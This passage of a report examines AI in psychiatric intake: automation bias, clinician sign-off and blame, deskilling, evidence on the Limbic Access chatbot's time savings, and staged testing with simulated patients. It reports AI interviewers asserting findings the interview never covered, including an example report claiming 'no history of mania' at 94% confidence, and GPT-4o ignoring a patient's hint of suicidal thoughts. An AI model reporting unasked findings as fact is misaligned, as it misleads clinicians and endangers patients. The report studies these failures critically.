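| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with brief reasons | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

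Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. The last column gives little support for that, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a bare answer (75%). The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness, but not in an analysis limited to cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

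The 80% figure for ranked lists is more worrying for psychiatry, where a list of possible disorders is the natural output. Clinicians may find it harder to reject a disorder that is listed first. The FDA accepts unranked lists as well as ranked ones, so a clinic can ask for the disorders in alphabetical order.

Quotations and citations also carry a risk. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, an AI that answers dermatology questions and cites medical sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

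In 48 instances, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 instances where they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign citation quality, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it matches the danger in Ms Keller's case, where genuine quotations about depression could persuade a clinician to stop looking for hypomania.

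*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring trial in ordinary clinics. A chatbot called PreA prepared an assessment before some patients saw a specialist. The researchers then tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used PreA, and did little better than chance. They found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans, so doctors were evidently not copying the AI's assessments wholesale. But the comparison cannot show what doctors did when an assessment was wrong, and the notes would also look alike if some doctors had hardly read the assessments.

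These experiments support using explanations to improve average decisions, but not to guard against error. An explanation can lead a clinician to accept a wrong diagnosis as well as a correct one. Explanations that list conflicting and missing evidence ought to work better, but Mohammadi and colleagues have not yet tested whether theirs improve clinicians' decisions.

### Testing the remedies

**Recording one's own judgement first** is the remedy with the best experimental support, though that support does not come from clinicians. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 members of the public to make choices about food with AI advice. Participants relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first, for example by requiring an initial answer, than when it gave simple explanations, but they liked those designs less. Chanda and colleagues required an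 initial answer from every physician, and the physicians still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. An initial answer therefore gives limited protection, but it shows when a clinician has changed their mind. Having clinicians answer first need not sacrifice the benefits of AI. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* describes, diagnosis was better than with conventional resources whether AI gave the first or the second opinion.

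Mental health practitioners can work this way without much difficulty. Alotaibi and colleagues had each practitioner mark the symptoms in a set of posts before comparing the marks with the model's. They did this to improve the model, so the study does not show whether the practitioners caught more errors.

**Confirming each criterion.** Roca, Zangri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit*, recommend presenting AI output as a draft and requiring clinicians to confirm or edit anything with clinical consequences. Their paper describes Psypilot, an AI platform for psychologists, and does not test this recommendation. The screen should start with no option selected and have no "approve all" button. The clinician would mark each criterion and, for those marked "present" or "denied", select the passage that supports the mark. Selecting a passage takes more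 thought than ticking a box. A tired clinician can still click on whatever the AI has highlighted, so the highlights should appear only after the clinician has chosen.

**Hiding confidence ratings.** PsyCIDRA labelled five of its reports on the held-out simulated cases "high confidence", and all five had the right first diagnosis. With so few cases, the true error rate for high-confidence reports could still be as high as about 45%. Of the 60 reports labelled "moderate", 19 were wrong. The simpler comparison system labelled 46 reports "high", and 15 of those were wrong, so the same label can mean very different things in two products. A clinic should hide confidence ratings until the clinician has decided, unless local tests show that the ratings distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones.

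Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of the opposite approach, in which physicians see ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The signal can direct physicians' attention to doubtful cases only if it shows low confidence when the AI is wrong. The AI's confidence in the AMIE clinic study would not have met this condition.

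Airport security staff occasionally see images of fake weapons among the real luggage, which keeps them alert and shows how many they miss. A clinic could similarly plant errors in drafts about invented or past patients and mix these with the real drafts. If 20 of 1,000 real drafts contain an error and the clinic adds 50 flawed ones, the share of flawed drafts rises from 2% to almost 7%, so reviewers have more reason to expect one. The planted errors should resemble the ones that matter, such as a draft saying the patient "denied" a symptom the AI never asked about. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 60%, but this is a rough estimate because the sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. Reviewers must know that the scheme exists, and the software must keep planted drafts out of real patients' records.

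**Caps on caseload.** None of these experiments tested a cap, so the case for one is indirect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. Verification is hard in psychiatry because it often means telephoning the patient. A clinic should therefore base the cap on how long a proper review takes, including calls, because a cap based on reading time alone would reward reviewers who skip them. It should also slow the AI's intake when the queue grows.

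Capping clinicians' workload is the most urgent remedy, because a clinician with no time to disagree will learn to record whatever conclusion they expect from the AI. Building a first judgement and individual confirmation into the software takes little work, and hiding a confidence score takes none, but these measures achieve little without the cap.

### Blame without control

The most serious objection to sign-off is that it protects everyone except the clinician who signs. That clinician did not write the AI's questions, cannot see how it reached its conclusion and may not control how many drafts arrive each hour, yet their name is on the diagnosis if it is wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person in it absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

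Automation bias makes the objection stronger. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two errors, one in which psychologists follow wrong advice despite contrary information and another in which they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. The paper argues that in both cases responsibility passes inappropriately from the psychologist's judgement to the software. Legal responsibility stays with the psychologist. Diligent review does not solve the problem, since the reviewing physicians' edits in the guardrailed AMIE study lowered diagnostic quality more often than they raised it.

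A clinician can control the use of an AI without understanding how the model works internally. A consultant psychiatrist cannot inspect a trainee's mind, but can question the patient, reject the trainee's diagnosis and stop the trainee from seeing patients. A clinic can give the person supervising an AI equivalent powers and enough time to use them. Patients also need someone who can reopen their case and answer for the decision. If the clinic removed the clinician, the AI would still make errors and patients would have nobody to contact about them.

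This reply holds for an AI-prepared assessment but not when a remote reviewer has two minutes per draft and no way to contact anyone. By signing, that reviewer can honestly confirm only that the draft matches the transcript. The clinic should say so in writing and make another clinician responsible for the diagnosis. It should also take responsibility for the workload and the approved wording of the questions, because the reviewer controls neither.

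### Losing the skill to disagree

A clinician can correct an AI only while they can still make the diagnosis without it. Research on colonoscopy suggests that this skill may fade when doctors use AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI that highlights possible growths. Doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

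There seems to be no comparable study of psychiatric interviewing. The skills at risk would be noticing that an answer does not fit and thinking of another way to ask. A clinician who spends most of the week reading completed interviews gets little practice at either.

Experience also affects how well people resist bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Most AI systems a clinic would buy may be wrong less often than the 30% in this experiment, but the result is still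 a reason not to give review work to the most junior staff just because it looks simple.

Trainees should learn to conduct and write up full diagnostic interviews before they review AI drafts. Qualified clinicians should keep doing some first assessments without AI, choosing the questions themselves. These interviews take up time that the AI was supposed to save, but they give the clinic a set of diagnoses that the AI has not influenced.

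### Two reports on Ms Keller

Here is a bad report on Ms Keller's interview at home:

> Ms Keller, 34, has a seven-month history of low mood, loss of interest, insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration, with marked impairment at work. She has no history of mania and is medically well. Her symptoms are consistent with major depressive disorder (confidence: 94%).

The AI's report reads like a competent clinical note, but it makes several clinical statements that the interview did not support. The patient said she was "still managing" at work. The AI did not ask about thyroid disease, so it had no basis for calling her medically well. It asked about mania by name but not about its symptoms. The report also leaves out her worry, and it counts poor concentration as a symptom although she did not report having it nearly every day.

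A good report on the same interview would list bipolar II disorder, generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder in alphabetical order, with no confidence score. Each quotation would link to its place in the transcript.

| Point | Evidence from the interview | Mark | What the clinician should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, tiredness | "Nearly every day" for all four | Present | Ask what disturbs her sleep |
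| Poor concentration | "More than half the days" | Unclear | Ask about the past week; this could be the fifth symptom |
| Impairment | "Still managing" at work | Unclear | Ask what she does to keep up |
| Worry | Most days for about seven months, hard to stop | Present | Ask whether it began before the low mood |
| Past hypomania | Said she had never had "a manic episode"; the AI asked nothing about sleep or energy | Unclear | Ask whether she has ever needed little sleep and still felt full of energy |
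| Thyroid disease | None | Not asked | Ask, and consider a blood test |

A hurried reviewer could approve the bad report in less than a minute. With the good report, the reviewer has no diagnosis to approve until someone has spoken to Ms Keller.

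## Measuring the clinician time saved

The good report on Ms Keller takes more of the clinician's time than the bad one, because someone has to speak to her before making a diagnosis. A fair figure for time saved has to include that conversation, the reading before it, and any administration the AI adds. Published figures usually leave out at least one of these.

The main evidence from routine care concerns the chatbot Limbic Access. About 40% of England's NHS Talking Therapies services use it, according to *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). NICE advises the health service on which treatments and technologies to adopt.

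### How services use Limbic Access

NHS Talking Therapies treats depression and anxiety disorders, and patients can refer themselves. The chatbot is on a service's website. It first checks that the patient is old enough and lives in the right area, then collects the contact and demographic details that a referral requires. It then asks whether the patient will also answer clinical questions. Those who agree describe their problem in their own words and complete the PHQ-9, the GAD-7, a short scale of how much symptoms interfere with work and social life, and some further screening questions. The chatbot adds the answers to the patient's record for the clinician to read.

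The current version also uses machine learning to infer the patient's most likely problems and to select extra questionnaires for particular anxiety disorders. According to Mircea and colleagues, the resulting report gives the patient's risk level, then the AI's suggested main and secondary problems, then the scores and the patient's own main concern. A clinician who wants to form an independent judgement would have to skip the AI's suggestions.

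This is AI-prepared assessment. The national manual for these services requires a clinician to assess every patient, usually in a phone call of 45 to 60 minutes, before recording what the problem is or offering treatment.

### The 2023 study

In *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (2023), Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues analysed records from November 2021 to August 2022 for 64,862 patients at nine services run by one provider, Everyturn Mental Health. Of these, 21,568 came through the chatbot and 43,294 by other routes, such as a phone call, a web form or a family doctor.

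| | Chatbot | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the clinician's assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Average wait for the assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Average wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Patients who dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Finished patients whose treatment level had changed | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Finished patients who had reliably recovered | 58% | 27.4% |

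All six differences were statistically significant. With so many patients, though, other differences between the groups were a more likely alternative explanation than chance. The groups may have differed before anyone assessed them, and the services treated them differently afterwards.

Patients chose their own route or had a doctor choose it for them. Those who picked the chatbot were less severely ill on average, and they may also have been more motivated. Rollwage and colleagues adjusted for severity, but they measured it by the level of treatment each patient was assigned. Clinicians choose that level after the assessment, so it is a poor guide to how ill the patient was beforehand, and the chatbot's report may have influenced their choice. The researchers had no demographic data on patients from the other routes and could not adjust for age or anything else besides severity.

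The time difference is particularly hard to interpret because Everyturn used the chatbot's answers to set appointment lengths, with shorter slots for milder cases. Some of the 12.7-minute difference may therefore reflect shorter bookings rather than faster work by clinicians. The paper's definition of assessment length does not distinguish between minutes booked and minutes spent.

This effect can be large. NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025) reports that one service using a rival product, Wysa's referral chatbot, booked 30-minute appointments instead of its usual 60 for 91% of the assessments where the patient had completed all the clinical questions. A service can quickly halve its average assessment time by booking shorter appointments, whether or not 30 minutes is long enough to ask about past hypomania.

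The lower rate of treatment changes is also ambiguous. Rollwage and colleagues treat a change as a sign that the first assessment chose the wrong level of treatment. But these services start many patients on a low-intensity treatment and move them to a more intensive one if it fails, so a change can equally be a sign of good care. Patients with milder symptoms would also need fewer changes.

Several of the authors worked for Limbic, which sells the chatbot, and the affiliations also include Everyturn. These ties are a good reason to want an independent group to replicate the result, though they do not make the figures wrong.

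### Patients who skipped the clinical questions

Rollwage and colleagues made a second comparison that avoids some of these problems. Among patients who used the chatbot, 20,860 answered the clinical questions and 686 did not. Assessments averaged 40.6 minutes for those who answered and 52.8 minutes for those who did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in severity, age, gender, ethnicity, disability or previous treatment, and all of them had been willing to use a chatbot.

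This is better evidence that advance information shortens assessments, but the scheduling rule also affects it, because the service had no basis for booking a shorter slot without a patient's answers. The 686 patients also chose to stop. When 32 former patients tested the chatbot, 12 found the list of questions long or potentially overwhelming, and eight found the questions emotionally hard. People who stop for those reasons may need a longer conversation anyway.

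Even if the saving is real, AI may account for little of it. Limbic told NICE's reviewers that clinicians spend about 3.9 minutes collecting demographic details and 4.6 minutes on questionnaires when a patient arrives by another route. An ordinary online form could collect both. The company attributed the remaining 4.2 minutes to better preparation, helped by the AI's suggested problems and its choice of anxiety questionnaires. But according to the reviewers, the 2023 study used an earlier version without the AI-selected anxiety questionnaires, which undermines that explanation.

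Some of the time saved on questionnaires may also be lost, because clinicians should repeat the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 if more than two weeks have passed since the patient completed them. Chatbot patients waited 15.2 days on average.

### Why the recovery gap invites caution

Patients counted as reliably recovered if their scores had improved by a set minimum and fallen below the clinical cut-off by the end of treatment. A recovery rate of 58% against 27.4% would be remarkable even for a new drug, so for a referral form it more likely means that the two groups were not comparable.

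The lower figure is the odd one, so something about the comparison patients or their records was unusual. *A ‘Cultural Models’ Approach to Psychotherapy for Refugees and Asylum Seekers* reports that nationally, 49.9% of patients who completed treatment recovered in 2022–23, although that measure does not require a minimum improvement. *PCE‐CfD and Long Covid* gives the national target for reliable recovery in 2024–25 as 48%. The chatbot group did somewhat better than both figures, and the comparison group did far worse. Judging by the sample sizes in the chatbot paper's significance tests, about 36% of all the patients who finished treatment recovered.

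Patients who skipped the clinical questions had a recovery rate of 46.9%, nearly 20 percentage points above that of patients from other routes, although their clinicians had received no extra clinical information. Better-informed assessments cannot explain that part of the gap, but selection can. The 46.9% is imprecise because only 153 of these patients had finished treatment, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 55%.

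Rollwage and colleagues reply that recovery rates also rose at whole services that adopted the chatbot, compared with matched services that did not. If the tool merely attracted patients who were going to recover anyway, a service's overall rate should not change. This is a fair argument that selection does not explain the whole gap, but it does not show that the tool's effect is as large as the gap. A service that buys new software may also change other things at the same time.

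### NICE's review and later studies

NICE's independent reviewers accepted that assessments were shorter but concluded that the net time saved was unknown, because nobody had properly counted the time clinicians spend reading what the chatbot collects. Limbic supplied data on 38 clinicians, who spent an average of 1 minute 53 seconds reading it, with wide variation. The company could not tell whether they read it before or during the appointment. One expert estimated that reviewing a referral took five minutes with Limbic Access and three without it, while two others thought it took at least ten without any such tool.

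Saving about two minutes of clinician time per referral would cover Limbic's fee, since an assessment costs the health service about £186 and Limbic charges at most £6.59 per referral. This calculation leaves out the cost of training and safety checks, and it assumes that the service can use the two minutes for other work.

In July 2025, NICE allowed services to use Limbic Access and Wysa's chatbot for three years while the companies collect more evidence. Most of the evidence until then had come from the companies or from authors affiliated with them. The reviewers listed several studies in progress. One continues the 2023 study's comparison of patients who arrived by different routes and is due to finish in December 2025. A randomised trial of Limbic Access compares two versions of the chatbot, so it cannot measure the time either saves over ordinary referral. Wysa's randomised trial compares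 its chatbot with other referral methods and measures assessment length, but its planned sample was only 100 participants.

### What clinicians say about their workload

In the newest study of Limbic Access, from April 2026, Mircea and colleagues surveyed 131 psychological wellbeing practitioners at nine NHS Talking Therapies services about their experience. These practitioners assess patients and deliver brief treatments. Each practitioner rated their assessments over the past 30 days twice, once for patients with a chatbot report and once for patients without. All ratings ran from 0 to 6.

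| Average rating | With the report | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing during assessments (higher is better) | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Ease of assessment tasks (higher is better) | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 3.5 | 3.9 |

Practitioners felt less stressed, less hurried and more confident with the report, but they did not report working significantly less hard or accomplishing significantly more. Among the assessment tasks, the largest differences were in preparing for the appointment and finishing it on time.

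All of these results are self-reported. Mircea and colleagues did not time any assessments, check any conclusions or follow any patients. The practitioners knew which patients had come through the chatbot, and those patients may have been easier to assess. Over 90% of the respondents had been in their role for less than five years, so the results may not apply to psychiatrists or experienced psychologists. Some of the authors are Limbic employees. The company's summary, *AI-driven Mental Health Decision Support Enhances Clinician Resilience and Preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026), claims that the tool "improves clinician wellbeing", although the paper reports only associations.

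Taken together, the evidence on Limbic Access is of quite different kinds:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Assessments are about 13 minutes shorter | Routine service data, affected by patients' choices and the scheduling rule |
| Reading the report takes about two minutes | Company data on 38 clinicians |
| Assessments are easier to finish on time | Self-report |
| Clinicians feel less stressed and better prepared | Self-report |
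| Clinicians reach more accurate conclusions | No direct measurement in either the 2023 or the 2026 study |

Relief from stress matters for its own sake in a workforce with high turnover. But feeling prepared is not the same as being right.

### A formula for net time

A clinic can work out its own saving from five quantities, all averages per patient:

**Net saving = U − (R + p × F + O)**

- *U* is the clinician's usual time for an assessment without AI, including reading the referral and writing the record.
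- *R* is the time spent reviewing the AI's material.
- *p* is the probability that the patient then needs a follow-up conversation with a clinician.
- *F* is the length of that follow-up, including failed calls and notes.
- *O* is overhead, such as alerts, technical faults, training and audits, spread across all patients.

In a hypothetical clinic that uses asynchronous sign-off, an assessment without AI usually takes 54 minutes of clinician time. With AI, reviewing the transcript and draft takes 15 minutes, 30% of patients need another 45 minutes, and overhead adds 3 minutes per patient. The average net saving is 54 − (15 + 0.30 × 45 + 3), or 22.5 minutes per patient.

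Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of patients who need follow-up reduces the saving by 4.5 minutes per patient. The saving reaches zero when *p* reaches (U − R − O) ÷ F, which here is 36 ÷ 45, or 80%. A slower review lowers that threshold. At 30 minutes per review, the clinic would save only 7.5 minutes per patient and would break even if 47% needed follow-up.

The next table shows variations of the same invented case. In the last row, AI prepares the assessment, and the clinician reads a short report and then sees every patient for 42 minutes.

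| Arrangement | Review | Follow-up (p × F) | Overhead | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off, 30% need follow-up | 15 | 13.5 | 3 | 22.5 minutes |
| Sign-off, 50% need follow-up | 15 | 22.5 | 3 | 13.5 minutes |
| Sign-off, 80% need follow-up | 15 | 36 | 3 | 0 |
| Sign-off, everyone needs follow-up | 15 | 45 | 3 | −9 minutes |
| AI-prepared assessment | 5 | 42 | 3 | 4 minutes |

The last row is the most relevant to a first diagnosis, which ought to include a clinician's interview. A four-minute saving could easily be lost, since the broadest alert rule in the earlier suicide-screening example would alone take six minutes per patient. The 40% saving reported for guardrailed AMIE should be grouped with the sign-off cases and does not account for follow-up calls.

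The formula measures only time, not whether the diagnosis is correct. The clinic saves 36 minutes if a reviewer signs off on major depressive disorder for Ms Keller without calling her, but loses 9 minutes if the reviewer calls and discovers her hypomania. A manager who judged reviewers by minutes saved would therefore reward a reviewer for misdiagnosing her.

Errors also take up time later, outside the period that most studies measure. Suppose sign-off leads to one additional wrong diagnosis in every 20 patients, and each error takes three hours of appointments to correct. That adds an average of 9 minutes per patient, reducing the 22.5-minute saving to 13.5 minutes.

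The clinic should time its ordinary assessments for several weeks before it introduces the AI. Afterwards, it should record the minutes clinicians actually spend, since booked slots show only the time expected. Software logs can measure review time, but they miss time spent reading a printed transcript and count time when a transcript is open but nobody is reading it. For a fair comparison, the clinic could randomly assign patients to AI intake or ordinary intake and keep appointment lengths the same in both groups. It should count every patient assigned to AI intake, including those who gave up halfway and needed a full assessment.

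### Where the saved minutes go

NICE's reviewers identified three uses for time saved in assessments. A service could assess the same number of patients with fewer clinicians and move the rest to treating patients, assess more patients and shorten the queue, or let clinicians discuss each patient's problems in more depth. In its final guidance, NICE expects services to use the time for more in-depth discussions and states that they would not use it to shorten conversations with patients or add appointments.

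In the 2023 study, clinicians saved time because appointments were shorter. If clinicians instead spend the saved time with patients, appointments will be as long as before, and the benefit will have to be measured as better assessments. A service should therefore decide how it wants to use the time before it starts measuring. Otherwise it may promise the same 13 minutes to managers as shorter appointments and to patients as better conversations.

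Time saved a few minutes at a time is also hard to use. At the 2023 averages, a clinician could see five chatbot patients in the time needed for four others, but only if the clinic rearranged the day's schedule. The practitioners in the 2026 survey did about 8.5 assessments a week. Even if all their patients used the chatbot, saving 12.7 minutes per assessment would free less than two hours a week. Using that time for more assessments would help reduce the waiting list, but it could also undo the relief that practitioners reported.

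Patients take on some of the work. Limbic told NICE that completing a referral takes most people about 9 minutes, and people with physical disabilities about 11. That extra time is reasonable if it spares them from repeating themselves at the appointment, but if they have to answer everything again, both they and the clinician lose time.

For a first diagnosis of depression or anxiety, the best use of the time saved is to ask about what the AI could not determine, such as whether the patient has ever had hypomania.

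### What to report beside the minutes

A figure for time saved means little without evidence that care did not get worse. Clinics and the companies that sell to them should publish measures of care quality with that figure, for both AI and ordinary intake.

| Measure | What a time figure alone could hide |
|---|---|
| Agreement between final diagnoses and independent structured interviews, in a random sample | Faster but less accurate diagnosis |
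| Share of required topics that a clinician or the AI actually covered | Minutes saved by leaving out questions |
| Share of patients whom a clinician contacted, and how often this changed the diagnosis | Reviewers who approve drafts to avoid making calls |
| Time from an urgent disclosure to a clinician's call | Routine reviews that delay the response to danger |
| Dropout, waiting times and reliable recovery, adjusted for severity at intake | Patients who give up, or a service that looks efficient because its patients are milder |
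| Unfinished AI interviews and patients' own ratings, by age, language and disability | Time saved only on patients who find the software easy |
| Clinicians' total hours, caseload and turnover, as well as their survey answers | Savings that the clinic has converted into more work |

The first measure takes the most time, but NICE's experts recommended this kind of comparison, in which the problem the clinician recorded is checked against a recognised gold-standard assessment. In a clinic that assesses 1,000 patients a year, 50 interviews of 75 minutes would take about 63 hours, or less than 4 minutes per patient assessed. A clinic that saves 22.5 minutes per patient would keep most of its saving, but the clinic in the table's last row would use up almost all of it.

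## Testing the system before use and auditing it afterwards

Testing the AI in four stages can expose many of its errors while few or no patients depend on it. If a clinic waits until launch to compare the AI with independent diagnostic interviews, it will discover those errors only after patients have been misdiagnosed. The thresholds in this table are a matter of judgement.

| Stage | What happens | What the clinic should see before moving on |
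|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | A program plays patients whose histories the testers know | An alert in each of 300 simulated emergencies; every required topic covered or marked "not asked"; no invented findings |
| Silent running | Real patients complete the AI interview as well as their usual assessment, and the treating clinician does not see the AI's output | Agreement with independent structured interviews at least as good as that of the clinic's usual assessments; no group of patients with clearly worse results |
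| Supervised use | A few dozen patients use the AI under live monitoring, and a clinician interviews each of them | Alerts answered on time; clinicians who catch most planted errors; no serious harm from the AI |
| Wider use with audit | All eligible patients can use the AI | Random audits and incident reports that stay within limits set beforehand |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a longer sequence for cardiology, adding tests at other sites and a randomised trial before general use. A single clinic can rarely run these, but it can ask the supplier for the results.

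Utah has set numerical thresholds for a narrower psychiatric task, the renewal of prescriptions. Legion Health, a virtual clinic, plans to let an AI renew them for stable patients, many of whom take antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the AI and physician must agree on more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, with a threshold of 99%, and monthly random samples follow. The pilot had not started by 2 December 2026, according to *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026).

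Legion's AI could pass the first threshold with four disagreements in 250, even though its true disagreement rate could still be nearly 4%. An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, would have failed it. Physicians there agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription and wanted more information about the rest, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Those physicians judged the information the AI had gathered, which would be too weak a test for a diagnosis.

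### The Johns Hopkins study

*Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI interviewer with clinicians on the same simulated patients. The Johns Hopkins University team wrote 12 cases and used three of them: major depression with suicidal thoughts, generalised anxiety and bipolar II disorder.

In the first version, a language model received a case and played the patient, but it invented and revised the patient's medical history during the interview. The team then gave each simulated patient about 200 "memories". Ten held the facts the researchers would score, and a language model wrote the rest to add everyday details. After each message from the interviewer, the software retrieves the five memories closest to it in meaning, with some randomness, and the simulated patient paraphrases them. The patients do not volunteer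 thoughts of self-harm, and they play down alcohol and drug use when first asked.

Six clinicians each interviewed one patient by text for about 20 minutes, then completed a form about what they had learned. GPT-4o conducted ten interviews, each limited to the average number of messages the clinicians had sent. The comparison covers two of the three cases because only one eligible clinician had interviewed the third patient. For the main comparison, GPT-4o also completed the form from the transcripts of the clinicians' interviews and its own.

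| | GPT-4o | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Case facts recovered | 88.0% (22 of 25) | 38.9% (7 of 18) |
| Unsupported inferences | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 27.8% (5 of 18) |
| Safety concern identified | 90.0% (9 of 10) | 50.0% (3 of 6) |
| Identified safety concern characterised | 33.3% (3 of 9) | 66.7% (2 of 3) |

The first row does not show that GPT-4o was the better interviewer. The ten scored facts were family psychiatric history, employment, living situation, relationship status, children, past treatment, and use of alcohol, tobacco, cannabis and other drugs. Most are social history, and none is about mood, sleep or past hypomania. An AI could get all ten from Ms Keller and still misdiagnose her. The clinicians also had only 20 minutes for a task that routinely takes over an hour at Johns Hopkins, and they may have used the time for more urgent matters. One, for example, asked about loss of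 pleasure, hopelessness and suicidal thoughts over six consecutive turns.

An unsupported inference here was a definite answer about a topic that the interview never raised. All of these answers were "no", and nearly all were correct because "no" is the usual answer to those questions, which makes unsupported inferences hard to notice. "No past hypomania" would also be correct for most patients, but it would be wrong for Ms Keller. Some of these errors may have arisen when GPT-4o filled in the form rather than when it conducted the interview. The paper does not clearly explain what the totals of 37 and 18 count.

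The safety result is the most useful to a supervisor. In six of its ten interviews, GPT-4o changed the subject without acknowledging what the patient had disclosed. When one patient said they sometimes got tired of everything but were not going to do anything, GPT-4o asked about concentration. But the percentages make the clinicians' advantage look larger than it is because they leave out interviews in which nobody identified the concern. Across all interviews, GPT-4o characterised the danger in 3 of 10 and the clinicians in 2 of 6, almost the same rate.

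With so few interviews, chance could explain much of this. The clinicians' result of two out of three has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99%. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might follow up better. A language model also scored whether each interviewer had identified and characterised the safety concern. A clinic should therefore use the method without relying on the percentages. It can replace the ten facts with its own list of required topics, have clinicians check the scoring, and report missing facts, unsupported inferences and safety follow-up separately. A combined score could let good recall of social history hide a failure to ask about suicide.

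### How far simulated patients can replace real ones

Simulated patients are useful only if they hold back information as real patients do. Mohammadi and colleagues created theirs with PsyCPG, a program that turns a psychiatric record into a patient profile and labels each fact with a rule for disclosing it. Depending on the rule, the simulated patient volunteers the fact, mentions it when the subject comes up, reveals it only in answer to a direct question, or withholds it at first. A clinic could use such rules to create a simulated Ms Keller who denies ever having had "a manic episode" but describes her good week when asked about sleeping little and feeling full of energy.

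Two psychology experts interviewed two simulated versions of each of 30 patients. The same language model played both versions, guided by a PsyCPG profile in one and given only the raw case and an instruction to play the patient in the other.

| | PsyCPG profile | Raw case |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality rating, out of 5 | 4.50 | 3.83 |
| Overall authenticity, out of 5 | 4.50 | 3.47 |
| Interviews with at least one error | 4 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
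| Patient disclosed too much | 3 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Patient expressed themselves artificially | 2 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Expert's first diagnosis matched the intended one | 29 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

PsyCPG clearly improves on simple role-play, but the experts did not interview any real patients for comparison, and nobody has validated their rating form. The experts reached the intended diagnosis in 97% of short text interviews (last row), which may even be a warning sign, because clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials often disagreed about real patients with depression. Real patients are probably vaguer and harder to diagnose than the simulated ones. Four of the six Johns Hopkins clinicians rated their simulated patients "moderately" realistic, one "slightly" and one "very".

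In the main PsyCIDRA tests, the same language model played the patient and conducted the interview. A model may interpret answers more easily when they are phrased as it would phrase them, so a clinic should use a different company's model for its simulated patients.

Tests with simulated patients give stronger evidence that a system is unsafe when it fails than that it is safe when it passes. An AI that ignores a simulated patient's suicidal remark will probably ignore some real ones, but one that responds well in every test may still fail with a real patient who is drunk, frightened or joking.

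### Silent running with real patients

Silent running, also called shadow mode, can expose faults that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* describes an AI for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance) was initially 0.90 but fell to 0.50 on new patients. The developers traced the problem to changes in the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format. After they corrected the model, it scored between 0.85 and 0.91. A psychiatric AI could fail similarly if its developers tested it on university students and a clinic used it with retired people.

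An AI interviewer is harder to test silently than an imaging program, which can analyse a scan the hospital has already taken. The interviewer needs the patient to answer its questions. If it goes before the clinician, it may remind the patient of something that they then tell the clinician. If it goes second, the patient has already rehearsed the answers, which makes the AI look better. The clinic should randomise the order and obtain consent for the extra interview. If a program only drafts diagnoses, the clinic can test it on transcripts of ordinary interviews.

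Safety alerts must reach a clinician even when the AI is being tested silently. *Transforming sepsis management* raises the ethical problem of an AI that produces potentially actionable results while clinicians receive no alert. If a patient tells the AI that he has been saving up tablets, a clinician must call him, even though the call changes his care and complicates the test.

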